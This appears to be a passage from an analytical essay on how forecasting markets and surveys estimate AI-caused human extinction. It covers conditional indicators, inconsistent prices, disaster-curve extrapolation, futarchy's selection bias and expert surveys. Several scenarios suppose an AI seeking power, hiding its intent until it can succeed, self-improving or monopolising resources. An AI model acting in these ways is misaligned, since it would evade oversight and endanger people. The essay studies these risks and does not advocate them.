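Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four indicators. By then their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey, partly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%. The group would multiply its estimate by 10.7 if all four indicators came true, and by 0.3 if none did. If these estimates are right, several indicators together would be far more informative than any single one.

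Timing mattered more for the experts, whose average estimate of the risk was about 17%. Indicators for 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, but those for 2030 removed only 0.63%. This is a problem for a market, because traders prefer questions that pay out soon, and people worried about AI learn the least from those questions.

The two groups also interpreted some events in opposite ways. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no artificial general intelligence (AGI) that passed tests of alignment, meaning that its goals matched what its developers intended. If so, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they took it to mean that no AGI existed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on the institute's related study, reports a similar split,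 with worried participants focusing mostly on alignment research and sceptics on lethal technologies and power-seeking behaviour.

### The four public indicators

In August 2024 the institute put four of its indicators on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also pairs each indicator with the extinction question. People on Metaculus submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so Metaculus is not a market.

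Administrative disempowerment comes closest to gradual resource monopolisation. It happens if, in one country, AI systems cross any of these thresholds by 2030:

- They freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, or assets worth 0.5% of national income.
- They stop at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election in a liberal democracy.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
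- They restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The indicator could give a false alarm about monopolisation because its rules don't require an AI to act against anyone's wishes. McCaslin and colleagues mention, for scale, that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. If each account had a different owner, that would be just over 1% of the population. An automated fraud filter that froze as many accounts for a full year could therefore trigger the indicator, and so could a repressive government that used AI to control travel. The indicator could also miss monopolisation altogether, since companies run by AI systems could buy half the world's farmland without crossing any of the thresholds.

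The revenue indicator requires income from deep learning to at least double over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030, which implies growth of at least eightfold from 2024 to 2030. It measures how fast AI is spreading but doesn't distinguish between pathways to extinction. The shutdown indicator comes true if an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop seeks power and its developers then try to disable it. A single act of autonomous hacking would count as seeking power, so the indicator covers anything from a minor laboratory incident to an attempt to seize weapons.

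The fourth indicator is met if AI kills over a million people within a year, no human in control of the system intended this, and an expert panel later finds that the response has barely reduced the risk of a repeat. An outbreak of a designed pathogen could qualify, but not if terrorists controlling the AI meant to cause it. The institute left its indicator on extinction-level pathogens out of the four, even though it was the 2030 question that the superforecasters most agreed was informative. The public set therefore has an indicator related to the slow squeeze but none specific to the engineered pandemic.

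A warning sign may not raise the risk of extinction. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also scare governments into action. The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question and that they may have doubted that this kind of incident would provoke a useful response. In its related study, many of the same people said that a series of disasters with large death tolls would *lower* their estimate. The missing clause about a feeble response matters because it rules out the possibility that the event prompts effective action. The fourth indicator includes a failed response, which probably helps explain why it would raise the superforecasters' estimate so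 much.

Even the probability of an indicator can be hard to estimate. The question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% on Metaculus in January 2025, with 16 forecasters, and at 34% on Manifold in December 2025, with five traders.

### Do the prices fit together?

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* puts the conditional estimates of extinction in one market. In May 2026 it had two traders and these prices:

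| Indicator | Price of extinction if it happens | Price of extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The overall risk of extinction is a weighted average of the two prices in each row, so it must lie between them. The shutdown row requires it to be at least 13%, while the revenue row requires it to be at most 13%. The only figure that fits both is 13%. Substituting it into the formula from the start of the section, with *x* for the chance of a shutdown and *y* for the chance that revenue keeps doubling, gives

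0.45*x* + 0.13(1 − *x*) = 0.13, so *x* = 0

0.13*y* + 0.05(1 − *y*) = 0.13, so *y* = 1

As displayed, the prices are consistent only if a shutdown is impossible and the doubling is certain. But the prices are rounded, so one shown as 13% could be anything from 12.5% to 13.5%. With the most favorable rounding, the chance of a shutdown could be as high as about 3%, or the chance of continued doubling as low as 88%.

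Forecasters elsewhere didn't consider a shutdown impossible. The question on this indicator, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, stood at 66% on Manifold in May 2025, with eight traders, and at 70% on Metaculus in October 2024, with 12 forecasters. Combined with the prices in the table, a 66% chance of a shutdown implies a 34% risk of extinction. Using administrative disempowerment instead of a shutdown implies a 17% risk of extinction with Manifold's probability for that event and a 10% risk with Metaculus's.

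The market's fourth pair of prices can't help narrow this range, because both are conditional on an AI catastrophe and don't cover cases where none occurs. Given a catastrophe, extinction is priced at 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% if it is sufficient.

Asking directly gives a much lower number. When 44 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), the median was 1%, but the mean was 19.1% because a minority gave very high estimates. By October 2025, 76 people had answered, and the headline figure was 2%, lower than any of the six prices in the table.

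Two traders can't be expected to keep six prices consistent, especially when a correction might not pay until 2100. Inconsistent forecasts also occur outside play-money markets. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to check whether P(C) × P(E | C) exceeded P(E). It never should, because extinction after the indicator can't be more likely than extinction in general. Their superforecasters often failed this check at first and had to revise their answers. A market could run the same check and show traders any contradiction. Prices that passed would be consistent, though they could all still be wrong.

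### From small disasters to large ones

Another approach is to run markets on AI disasters of increasing size, such as those that kill at least a thousand, a million or a hundred million people. Most traders would survive the smaller disasters and could collect their winnings. A reader plots the prices against the death tolls and extends the curve to extinction. *The curve of AI death*, a proposal for a set of such markets on Manifold, compares the ideal version of this curve to the bond market's yield curve, which shows interest rates for loans of different lengths.

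The curve needs an assumed shape. *The curve of AI death* suggests a power law, which roughly describes the sizes of plagues, wars and financial crises:

P(at least N deaths) = *k* × N^(−*a*)

Under a power law, each tenfold rise in deaths divides the probability by the same amount. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 100,000 people at 10%, and the chance of one that kills at least a million at 5%. Each tenfold step then halves the probability. There are about 3.9 such steps from one million deaths to eight billion, so the chance of extinction is 5% × 0.5^3.9, or about 0.33%.

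Because the extinction estimate is extrapolated far beyond the data, small changes in a price can change it a lot. If the price for a million deaths were 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 0.11%, and at 6% it would be 0.82%. A trader who moved a thin market from 4% to 6% could therefore multiply the implied risk of extinction by about seven. Early prices on one Manifold series were inconsistent. The price for at least 1,000 deaths before 2029 was 55%, and the price for at least 10,000 was 56%, although the higher toll cannot be more likely. Each of those markets had fewer than 15 traders.

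The markets also need rules for deciding when AI is to blame. A user asked whether a pandemic that killed more than ten million people would count if it came from a bioweapon that a laboratory had used AI to design. The creator hadn't decided, but would be more likely to count it if the AI's contribution explained why the pathogen was so infectious and deadly, and less likely if workers had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record. An engineered pandemic is one of the likelier routes to a large death toll, so this uncertainty could affect every price on the curve.

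### A few deaths or everyone

Extending the curve makes sense only if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. Some people instead expect AI to kill very few people until it kills everybody. *The curve of AI death* accepts that the curve for AI may jump more sharply than those for plagues or wars. But it argues that the case for an all-or-nothing outcome rests on thought experiments and vague terms, which are too weak to outweigh the pattern of other disasters.

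Yudkowsky takes the opposite view, since he expects most AI disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people to kill everyone. He made that point under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, where another user asked him what would make AI go suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone.

One possible answer is that an AI trying to remove humans, unlike a virus, would have a reason to wait until it could succeed, since a failed attempt would put people on guard. A reader of the institute's summary similarly argued that the most dangerous AI systems will probably be good at avoiding warning shots. This argument doesn't apply to accidents, or to people who use AI to make a pathogen and release it as soon as they can. Deaths from those causes could well follow a smooth curve, so the curve's shape may differ between versions of the same pathway.

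Metaculus asks forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity is to kill at least 95%. The median answer at one point was 50%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 87.5%. A median of 50% is consistent with both the all-or-nothing view and a smooth curve. If each tenfold rise in deaths halves the probability of a catastrophe at least that large, the chance of going from 10% to 95% is about 51%. An answer of 15% implies a much steeper curve, in which each tenfold rise divides the probability by about seven, while 87.5% implies a nearly flat one, in which most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill almost everyone. The forecasters' answers therefore span both sides of the dispute.

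Market prices can't easily settle whether the all-or-nothing view is right, because traders ignore the disasters that would kill them. If it is right, extrapolating from the prices for smaller disasters will still make extinction look unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that it kills more than a million people but leaves most alive. The true chance of at least a million deaths is 6%, but by the break-even formula for events that people might not survive, a market on that outcome would be priced at only 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1.1%. A reader who assumed that each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability would then estimate a 0.07% risk of extinction, about a seventieth of the true figure.

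If AI systems gradually monopolised resources and priced people out of food and housing, the deaths might be recorded as the result of poverty or illness and the birth rate might fall, but no single incident would pass even the lowest threshold.

### Multiplying along a chain

Metaculus also has a chain of questions that lead step by step to extinction, and their answers can be multiplied together. The first, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), concerns a fall of that size within five years. In August 2025 it stood at 35%, with 398 forecasters. The table combines it with later questions in the chain. The low and high columns show the range of the middle half of the answers, taken from earlier readings for the second and third questions. No range was available for the last question, so all three columns use its middle estimate.

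| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| AI is the cause | 15% | 27% | 75% |
| The disaster kills at least 95% | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Product | 0.05% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

The middle column gives a risk of about 1%, half of what Metaculus forecasters said when asked directly. The high product is about 175 times the low one, even though the high and low values in each row differ by no more than a factor of six. This shows how quickly modest disagreements can compound, but the table overstates the likely error because few people would give the low or the high answer at every step.

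If *n* estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of *f*, and their errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about *f*^√*n*. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of *f*^*n*. For four estimates, each wrong by a factor of two, the product is off by a factor of about four in the first case and sixteen in the second. Errors about AI probably are in the same direction to some extent, because someone who overestimates what AI systems will be able to do will overestimate both the chance that they cause a catastrophe and the number of people they kill.

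Each step's probability must also be conditional on all the earlier steps. The last one isn't, because the 22% is the chance of extinction after the population falls below 400 million for any reason. That chance could be different after an AI attack, when survivors might still face the AI, than after a nuclear war, when they would face cold and hunger. If it were 60% after an AI disaster, the product would rise from 1.0% to 2.8%.

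To get the probability of extinction by engineered pandemic, a reader would also have to multiply by the pathway share, which is uncertain too. For a slow squeeze, the chain might fail at the first step. If the population shrank by 2% a year from 2026, it would be below two billion by 2100 but would never fall by 10% within five years. A chain that starts with such a fall would therefore assign this future zero probability.

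## Do the prices show which pathway to guard against?

A government could use these markets to compare the price of extinction with and without some policy and choose the option with the lower price, or to find the pathway with the largest share and spend its money there. Either method can lead to bad decisions even when every price is an accurate conditional probability.

### A moratorium that looks dangerous

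In an invented example, legislators are considering a moratorium on frontier AI development. AI systems either are alarmingly hard to control or mostly do what people want. A moratorium would reduce the risk of extinction in both cases, but legislators are far more likely to pass it when something has frightened them.

| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of extinction without a moratorium | 30% | 4% |
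| Risk of extinction with a moratorium | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that legislators pass it | 60% | 5% |

With E again for AI extinction and M for the moratorium, the conditional probabilities are

P(E | M) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 15.5%

P(E | no M) = (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 6.5%

Anyone who chose the option with the lower price would vote against a moratorium, even though it cuts the risk by at least a third in either kind of world. The moratorium's price is high because three quarters of the worlds that have one are alarming, compared with about a tenth of the worlds that don't.

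If a moratorium were imposed whatever the state of the world, the risk would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%, compared with 9.2% if it were never imposed. The difference between these causal probabilities is the moratorium's effect. Someone who hears that a moratorium has passed would use the conditional probabilities instead to judge how worried to be.

The gap can appear even if every trader understands the policy perfectly. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), everyone knows that the result of a US election won't affect the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 whoever wins. But a foreign leader's survival in office affects both the risk of an attack and the vote, so market prices imply a risk of 1/3 if one candidate wins and 1/4 if the other does. A trader who bet on 2/7 for both would lose money on average.

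Real prices raise the same question. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) discusses a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft, is probably right. But the declaration could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and likely to take other risks.

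### Choosing the right moment

Hanson accepts that decision selection bias exists but thinks designers can usually avoid it. He explains in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. He therefore wants people who know what the decision-makers know to trade in the market, and he wants prices measured over a short, announced period just before the decision. In the moratorium example, traders would by then know which world they were in. They would price extinction at 20% with a moratorium and 30% without one in the alarming world, or at 2% and 4% in the calm one, so the prices would correctly favor a moratorium in both.

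*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses a small experiment that supports him on timing. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. The organiser would toss whichever coin had the higher price and refund bets on the other. A day before trading closed, he would reveal which type coin B was. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, although A was slightly more likely to land heads. They had good reason to, because they would get their money back if B turned out to be the tails coin. After the reveal, the prices were right.

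Hanson suggests that when nobody knows when a decision will come, a market should run before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. That would be awkward for a moratorium, which legislators might negotiate for months and then have to enforce. AI companies and intelligence agencies may also know things about the danger that they won't reveal by trading.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that the bias would remain even if the market itself made the decision. Its example is a bailout that would help an economy through a crisis. If traders believe the market will approve the bailout only when most of them privately expect a crisis, each must treat approval as a sign of crisis and pay less for contracts that depend on it. The market may then reject a bailout that would have helped. According to the essay, the bias is worst when each trader knows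 little, which is also when pooling their knowledge would be most useful.

Hanson thinks serious cases are rare, because his own worst-case example, about dismissing a chief executive, required an unusual pattern of correlations. He may be right about most decisions, but his argument fits a moratorium poorly, because the evidence that would persuade legislators to pass one is mostly evidence that AI is dangerous.

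There is little evidence from working markets. The same essay cites markets at Ford on whether customers would like proposed car features, conditional on Ford testing them. Traders were far too optimistic about the less popular features. The essay suggests they assumed that any feature Ford chose to test must have some merit, but it calls this evidence circumstantial.

### Leaving it to chance

Random decisions remove the bias because traders learn nothing about the world from a coin toss. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the government decides for itself. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the government follows a coin toss. If payment were guaranteed, traders would price the moratorium at its causal figures, 5.6% and 9.2%.

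Governments are unlikely to decide on a moratorium by tossing a coin. Hanson suggests a less demanding option, which is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise have adopted. A commenter on his post asked whether the market would have to count only those random rejections. In the moratorium example, it would. If the market counts random and ordinary rejections together, the price without a moratorium rises only from 6.5% to 6.6%. If it counts only the random ones, that price is 23.5%, well above the 15.5% with a moratorium. The comparison then correctly shows that the moratorium helps in the kinds of world where legislators want one.

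*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a similar calculation about occasionally overruling the market with a coin flip, and concludes that small amounts of randomness achieve little. In the moratorium example, too, coin flips would have to decide about 55% of cases before the two prices were in the right order. Settling bets only when a coin flip decides also encourages manipulation. The essay calculates that if bets count in one case in a hundred and officials usually follow the prices in the rest, a company competing for a contract could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value on keeping its price high and still come out ahead. An AI company could do the same to defeat a moratorium.

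Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* proposed another method in January 2026, using further markets to forecast what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. By that day, traders should know whether the world is alarming. Today's forecast of that day's price conditional on a moratorium would therefore be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%, which is the causal estimate. The method fails if legislators still know something that traders don't. Separate markets for alarming and calm worlds would give the same answer, but each further yes/no factor doubles the number of markets. Ten factors would require 2,048 markets, and traders would have to agree on which ten mattered.

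A better payout formula can't replace these methods. Dynomight proves in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that if a market refunds every bet whenever the final price falls below some threshold, no payout rule makes traders bid what they believe about the policy's effect. In the proof, two traders agree about every case in which the bets stand, but disagree about what the policy would do in the cases that end in refunds. Every formula pays them the same, so they bid the same. The proof doesn't apply to markets with random decisions, because these sometimes settle bets that would otherwise have been refunded.

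All these remedies depend on paying the winners, which markets on extinction can't do. The eve-of-vote market does pay living traders, but for predicting a price that no one has a profit motive to keep accurate. Without that motive, there is little reason to use a conditional market for this purpose, since researchers can ask forecasters in a survey how dangerous AI would be if a government imposed a moratorium by coin toss.

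### The AI Pathways workshop

In 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people, a mix of Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy, tried to find policies that would reduce the risk of extinction or similar disaster from misaligned AI.

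The organisers began with four stories about 2030. In two, people stay in control, either by enforcing a limit on AI or by putting a single superintelligent system under shared international governance. In the third, a company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity dies out. In the fourth, people delegate more and more decisions to competing AI systems, and the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it. Experts suggested developments that would push the world towards each story. Small teams then forecast how likely a policy would be if an event happened, or how likely a dangerous development would be if a government adopted a policy.

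The most striking forecasts were about software agents that call a language model repeatedly and might rewrite their own code to become more capable. The median forecast for such self-improvement was 90% without restrictions on these calls, 67% with restrictions, and 60% if the government also banned the open release of powerful models. Participants gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. Metaculus concluded that, for anyone worried about self-improving agents, making the restrictions more likely could have a large impact. If the restrictions cause the whole 23-point gap, raising their chance of adoption from 7% to 50% would cut the probability of self-improvement from about 88% to 78.5%.

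Another of the workshop's results shows why the gap might not be causal. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and at 10% if it didn't, because they expected a scare to make such policies politically possible. If restrictions on model calls also tend to follow scares, and scares are more common where self-improvement is close, the 67% is too high and the policy works better than it appears. The 67% could also be too low, because a government willing to restrict model calls would probably take other precautions too, and the figure would include their effect.

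The participants may have avoided the problem by answering the causal question. For example, they reasoned about the policy's effects when they predicted that limits on computing power would increase the number of leading AI laboratories, partly because the top ones could no longer race ahead. A conditional market would have penalised them for reasoning this way, but they weren't betting. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts weren't authoritative.

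### Closing one route to extinction

The workshop's participants mostly looked at policies that would take effect before an AI system could kill anyone, and such policies might reduce the risk from several pathways at once. A pathway market can lead a government to focus on a single pathway instead, usually the one with the largest share. That share is a poor guide if an AI can switch methods when one is blocked.

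Suppose gradual resource monopolisation has a 40% share, and an AI blocked there would succeed by another route three times in four. Closing the pathway completely then removes only a quarter of the 40%, or 10% of the total risk. In general,

fraction of risk removed = pathway share × fraction of the pathway closed × (1 − chance of success by another route)

The last factor depends on who or what chose the method. A superintelligence that had chosen a pathogen to kill all humans would probably switch to another method if vaccines made the pathogen useless. A terrorist group that had used AI to design the same pathogen might have no other way to kill everyone, and nobody would look for another method if an accidental release were made harmless. The table divides an invented 30% share for engineered pandemics along these lines.

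| Version of the pathway | Pathway share | Chance of extinction by another route if this one is closed | Fraction of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI monopolises resources in order to remove humans | 40% | 75% | 10% |
| An AI chooses a pathogen in order to remove humans | 18% | 75% | 4.5% |
| People misuse AI to make a pathogen, or release one by accident | 12% | 10% | 10.8% |

The smallest share offers the largest reduction in risk, but a market that lists only "engineered pandemic" combines it with other shares in a single answer. A market creator who wanted to guide spending could split the answers by who chose the method as well as by the method.

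Monopolisation needn't involve a plan either. In the workshop's story of competing AI systems, no single system decides to get rid of people, so blocking one route wouldn't prompt a system to look for another way to kill them. Some substitution would still be likely. If a law kept AI-run companies from buying farmland, competition might push them towards water or energy, and people could be priced out of those. A broader law could address this because it would happen within the same pathway, whereas protection against a determined superintelligence has to cover methods that nobody has listed.

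Substitution also affects how much each further defence achieves. If an AI has three methods and any one of them would work, all the risk remains until the third is closed. A government that judged defences one at a time would see no benefit from the first two and might give up. But an AI forced to use its second choice may need more time or take more risks, which gives people a better chance to notice. The 75% in the example allows for some failures of this kind, but nobody has measured the true figure, and it cannot be inferred from the order of the answers in Kendiukhov's market.

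### Near misses

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets on near misses, including accidents in biotechnology and conventional wars between nuclear powers. It argues that in markets on extinction itself, people who overestimate the risk and bet on it gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. Near misses are survivable and happen repeatedly, so people lose money for erring in either direction.

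That should make forecasts of near misses more accurate, but they can still mislead people about extinction. Suppose that over twenty years there are ten dangerous releases of designed pathogens, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and one attempt by AI systems to monopolise resources, with a 20% chance. An accurate market would predict ten times as many near misses from pathogens as from monopolisation, yet the chance of extinction would be about 10% from pathogens and 20% from monopolisation. To convert a forecast of near misses into a forecast of extinction, a reader needs the chance that each near miss would have ended in extinction, and no market can settle that.

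A frightening outbreak might also lead governments to screen synthetic DNA and stockpile vaccines, which would make the pathway less likely just as it drew more attention. If traders raised its share anyway, anyone following the price would put more money into defences that already existed.

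## How do the prices compare with surveys of experts?

Experts have answered nearly the same question that Kendiukhov's market puts to traders. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), researchers in AI safety and governance supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects whether or not it kills everyone. They then estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that had happened. Clarke and his co-authors wrote to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. The list had five scenarios and a catch-all "other" answer:

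- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
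- **War:** developments in AI lead to or worsen a war, and people cause the catastrophe with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

Respondents did not rate any one scenario as clearly the most likely. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Most of the unlisted scenarios that respondents described had never appeared in print.

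Individual respondents had much stronger opinions than these averages suggest. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Estimates for superintelligence were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

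The means are close to the 16.7% that each of the six answers would get in an equal split. The median respondent also gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control, as an equal split would. Partition dependence, the tendency towards an equal split among the listed answers, could produce both results. However, 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, so few of them can have divided the probability evenly. Most of the evenness in the means must come from opposing opinions that cancel out, though partition dependence may have made the means more alike.

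### Different scenarios, different condition

The survey's scenarios mostly describe who causes the catastrophe and why, while the market's answers describe how people die. A designed pathogen could be the weapon in a case of misuse, in a war or in a takeover by a superintelligence. To get from the survey to a pathway share, a reader would need

pandemic's share = sum over all scenarios of (scenario's share × chance that a pathogen is the method in that scenario)

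and Clarke and colleagues measured only the first factor. Suppose two readers accept 16% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". Both think that half of misuse cases would involve a pathogen. One puts the chance at 5% in every other scenario, which gives the pandemic a share of about 12%. The other agrees except that she expects a superintelligence or a group of influence-seeking AI systems to use a pathogen four times in five, which gives about 36%.

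Gradual resource monopolisation is hard to match to a single scenario too. It resembles the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, in which people lose influence little by little, but that scenario can end with billions of people alive and powerless. It also resembles the scenario about influence-seeking AI, if the systems acquire land and money before they act against people.

The survey asks about existential catastrophes and the market about extinction, and this difference matters as much as the list of scenarios. Suppose superintelligence and easy-to-measure goals each account for 15% of existential catastrophes, but the first kills everyone in eight cases out of ten and the second in one out of ten. Superintelligence would then account for eight times as many extinctions, so scenarios with equal shares in the survey could have very different prices in the market.

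Clarke and his co-authors defined the condition broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader noticed that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The reply was that the definition was meant to include such cases, but that the instructions should have made this clear. According to the same discussion, the scenarios also overlapped somewhat, and the results should be treated only as rough indications.

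So the survey neither supports nor contradicts the order Kendiukhov reported, with the slow squeeze first and the pandemic second. In 2020 the specialists did not agree on which scenario was most likely. Their views were also changing, since 69% had lowered their estimate for superintelligence since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some had simply shifted probability to newer scenarios, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years.

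### Newer surveys of separate dangers

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the conditional question, but several cover particular dangers. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked about worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. It published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), around 70% of the researchers thought it a substantial or extreme concern that dangerous groups could get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

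The survey question measured worry, which depends on both likelihood and severity, and it wasn't conditional on extinction. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers think the pandemic is more likely to cause extinction than anything an AI might do by itself. A researcher could worry more about viruses because she expects one to kill a million people, while believing that only a misaligned AI could kill everyone.

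In 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to rate 24 areas of AI risk, then revise their answers after seeing the group's, a process called the Delphi method. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. Even with reasonable precautions, they put the chance at 12% for dangerous capabilities and 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

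Those figures are high because the threshold for harm is low. MIT Sloan explains that more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm would qualify, so a cyberattack that caused large enough losses could count without killing anyone. An AI-designed pathogen might fall under both of the areas rated at 12%. The study can help rank large disasters, but it gives little idea of how likely each cause of extinction is relative to the others.

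The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI-enabled biorisk memo* reports a 2025 survey of specialists, most with doctorates and many of them biologists, on the risk of a human-caused epidemic, one step towards an engineered pandemic. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers, so both groups thought AI could make such an epidemic about five times as likely. However, an epidemic is much less severe than extinction, and the survey had no matching question about monopolisation.

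### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most surveys ask for total risk, the probability that AI causes extinction or some other disaster in any way. The most elaborate was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and related subjects. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams over four stages. The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts on long-range questions and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

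The tournament used the usual thresholds for catastrophe (10% of humanity dying within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, across all causes, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

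The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. Their figures for an AI catastrophe were 2.13% and 12%, so both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Participants who doubted extinction argued that the logistics would be extremely hard and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. This argument applies mainly to an AI that has to seek people out, and less to one that covers the planet's farmland with solar panels and data centres.

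The tournament can't separate an engineered pandemic from other AI pathways, because participants forecast AI and engineered pathogens as separate risks. Superforecasters put a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% by 2100. A pandemic that someone designed with AI could belong under either heading or both. If they counted every such pandemic under both, it could account for at most 0.8 / 2.13, or 38%, of the AI catastrophes they expected. If they counted it only as a pathogen risk, its share of their AI figure would be zero. And if they counted it only as an AI risk, the 0.8% would set no upper limit at all. (The calculation also treats two medians as if they came from one person.)

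The institute has since started a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the results from late spring 2026. The median expert estimated 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

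Between the two projects, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 barely rose, from 2.13% to 2.4%, but their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold from 0.01%, even though four fewer years remained. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. The two projects used different experts, so this drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

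Panel members mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation provoked by AI, and an uncontrolled AI that turns against people. Insider.gr doesn't report how many members named each. Gradual monopolisation is missing from the list, perhaps because a question about mass deaths makes people think of sudden disasters. One participant thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

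### What divided the two sides

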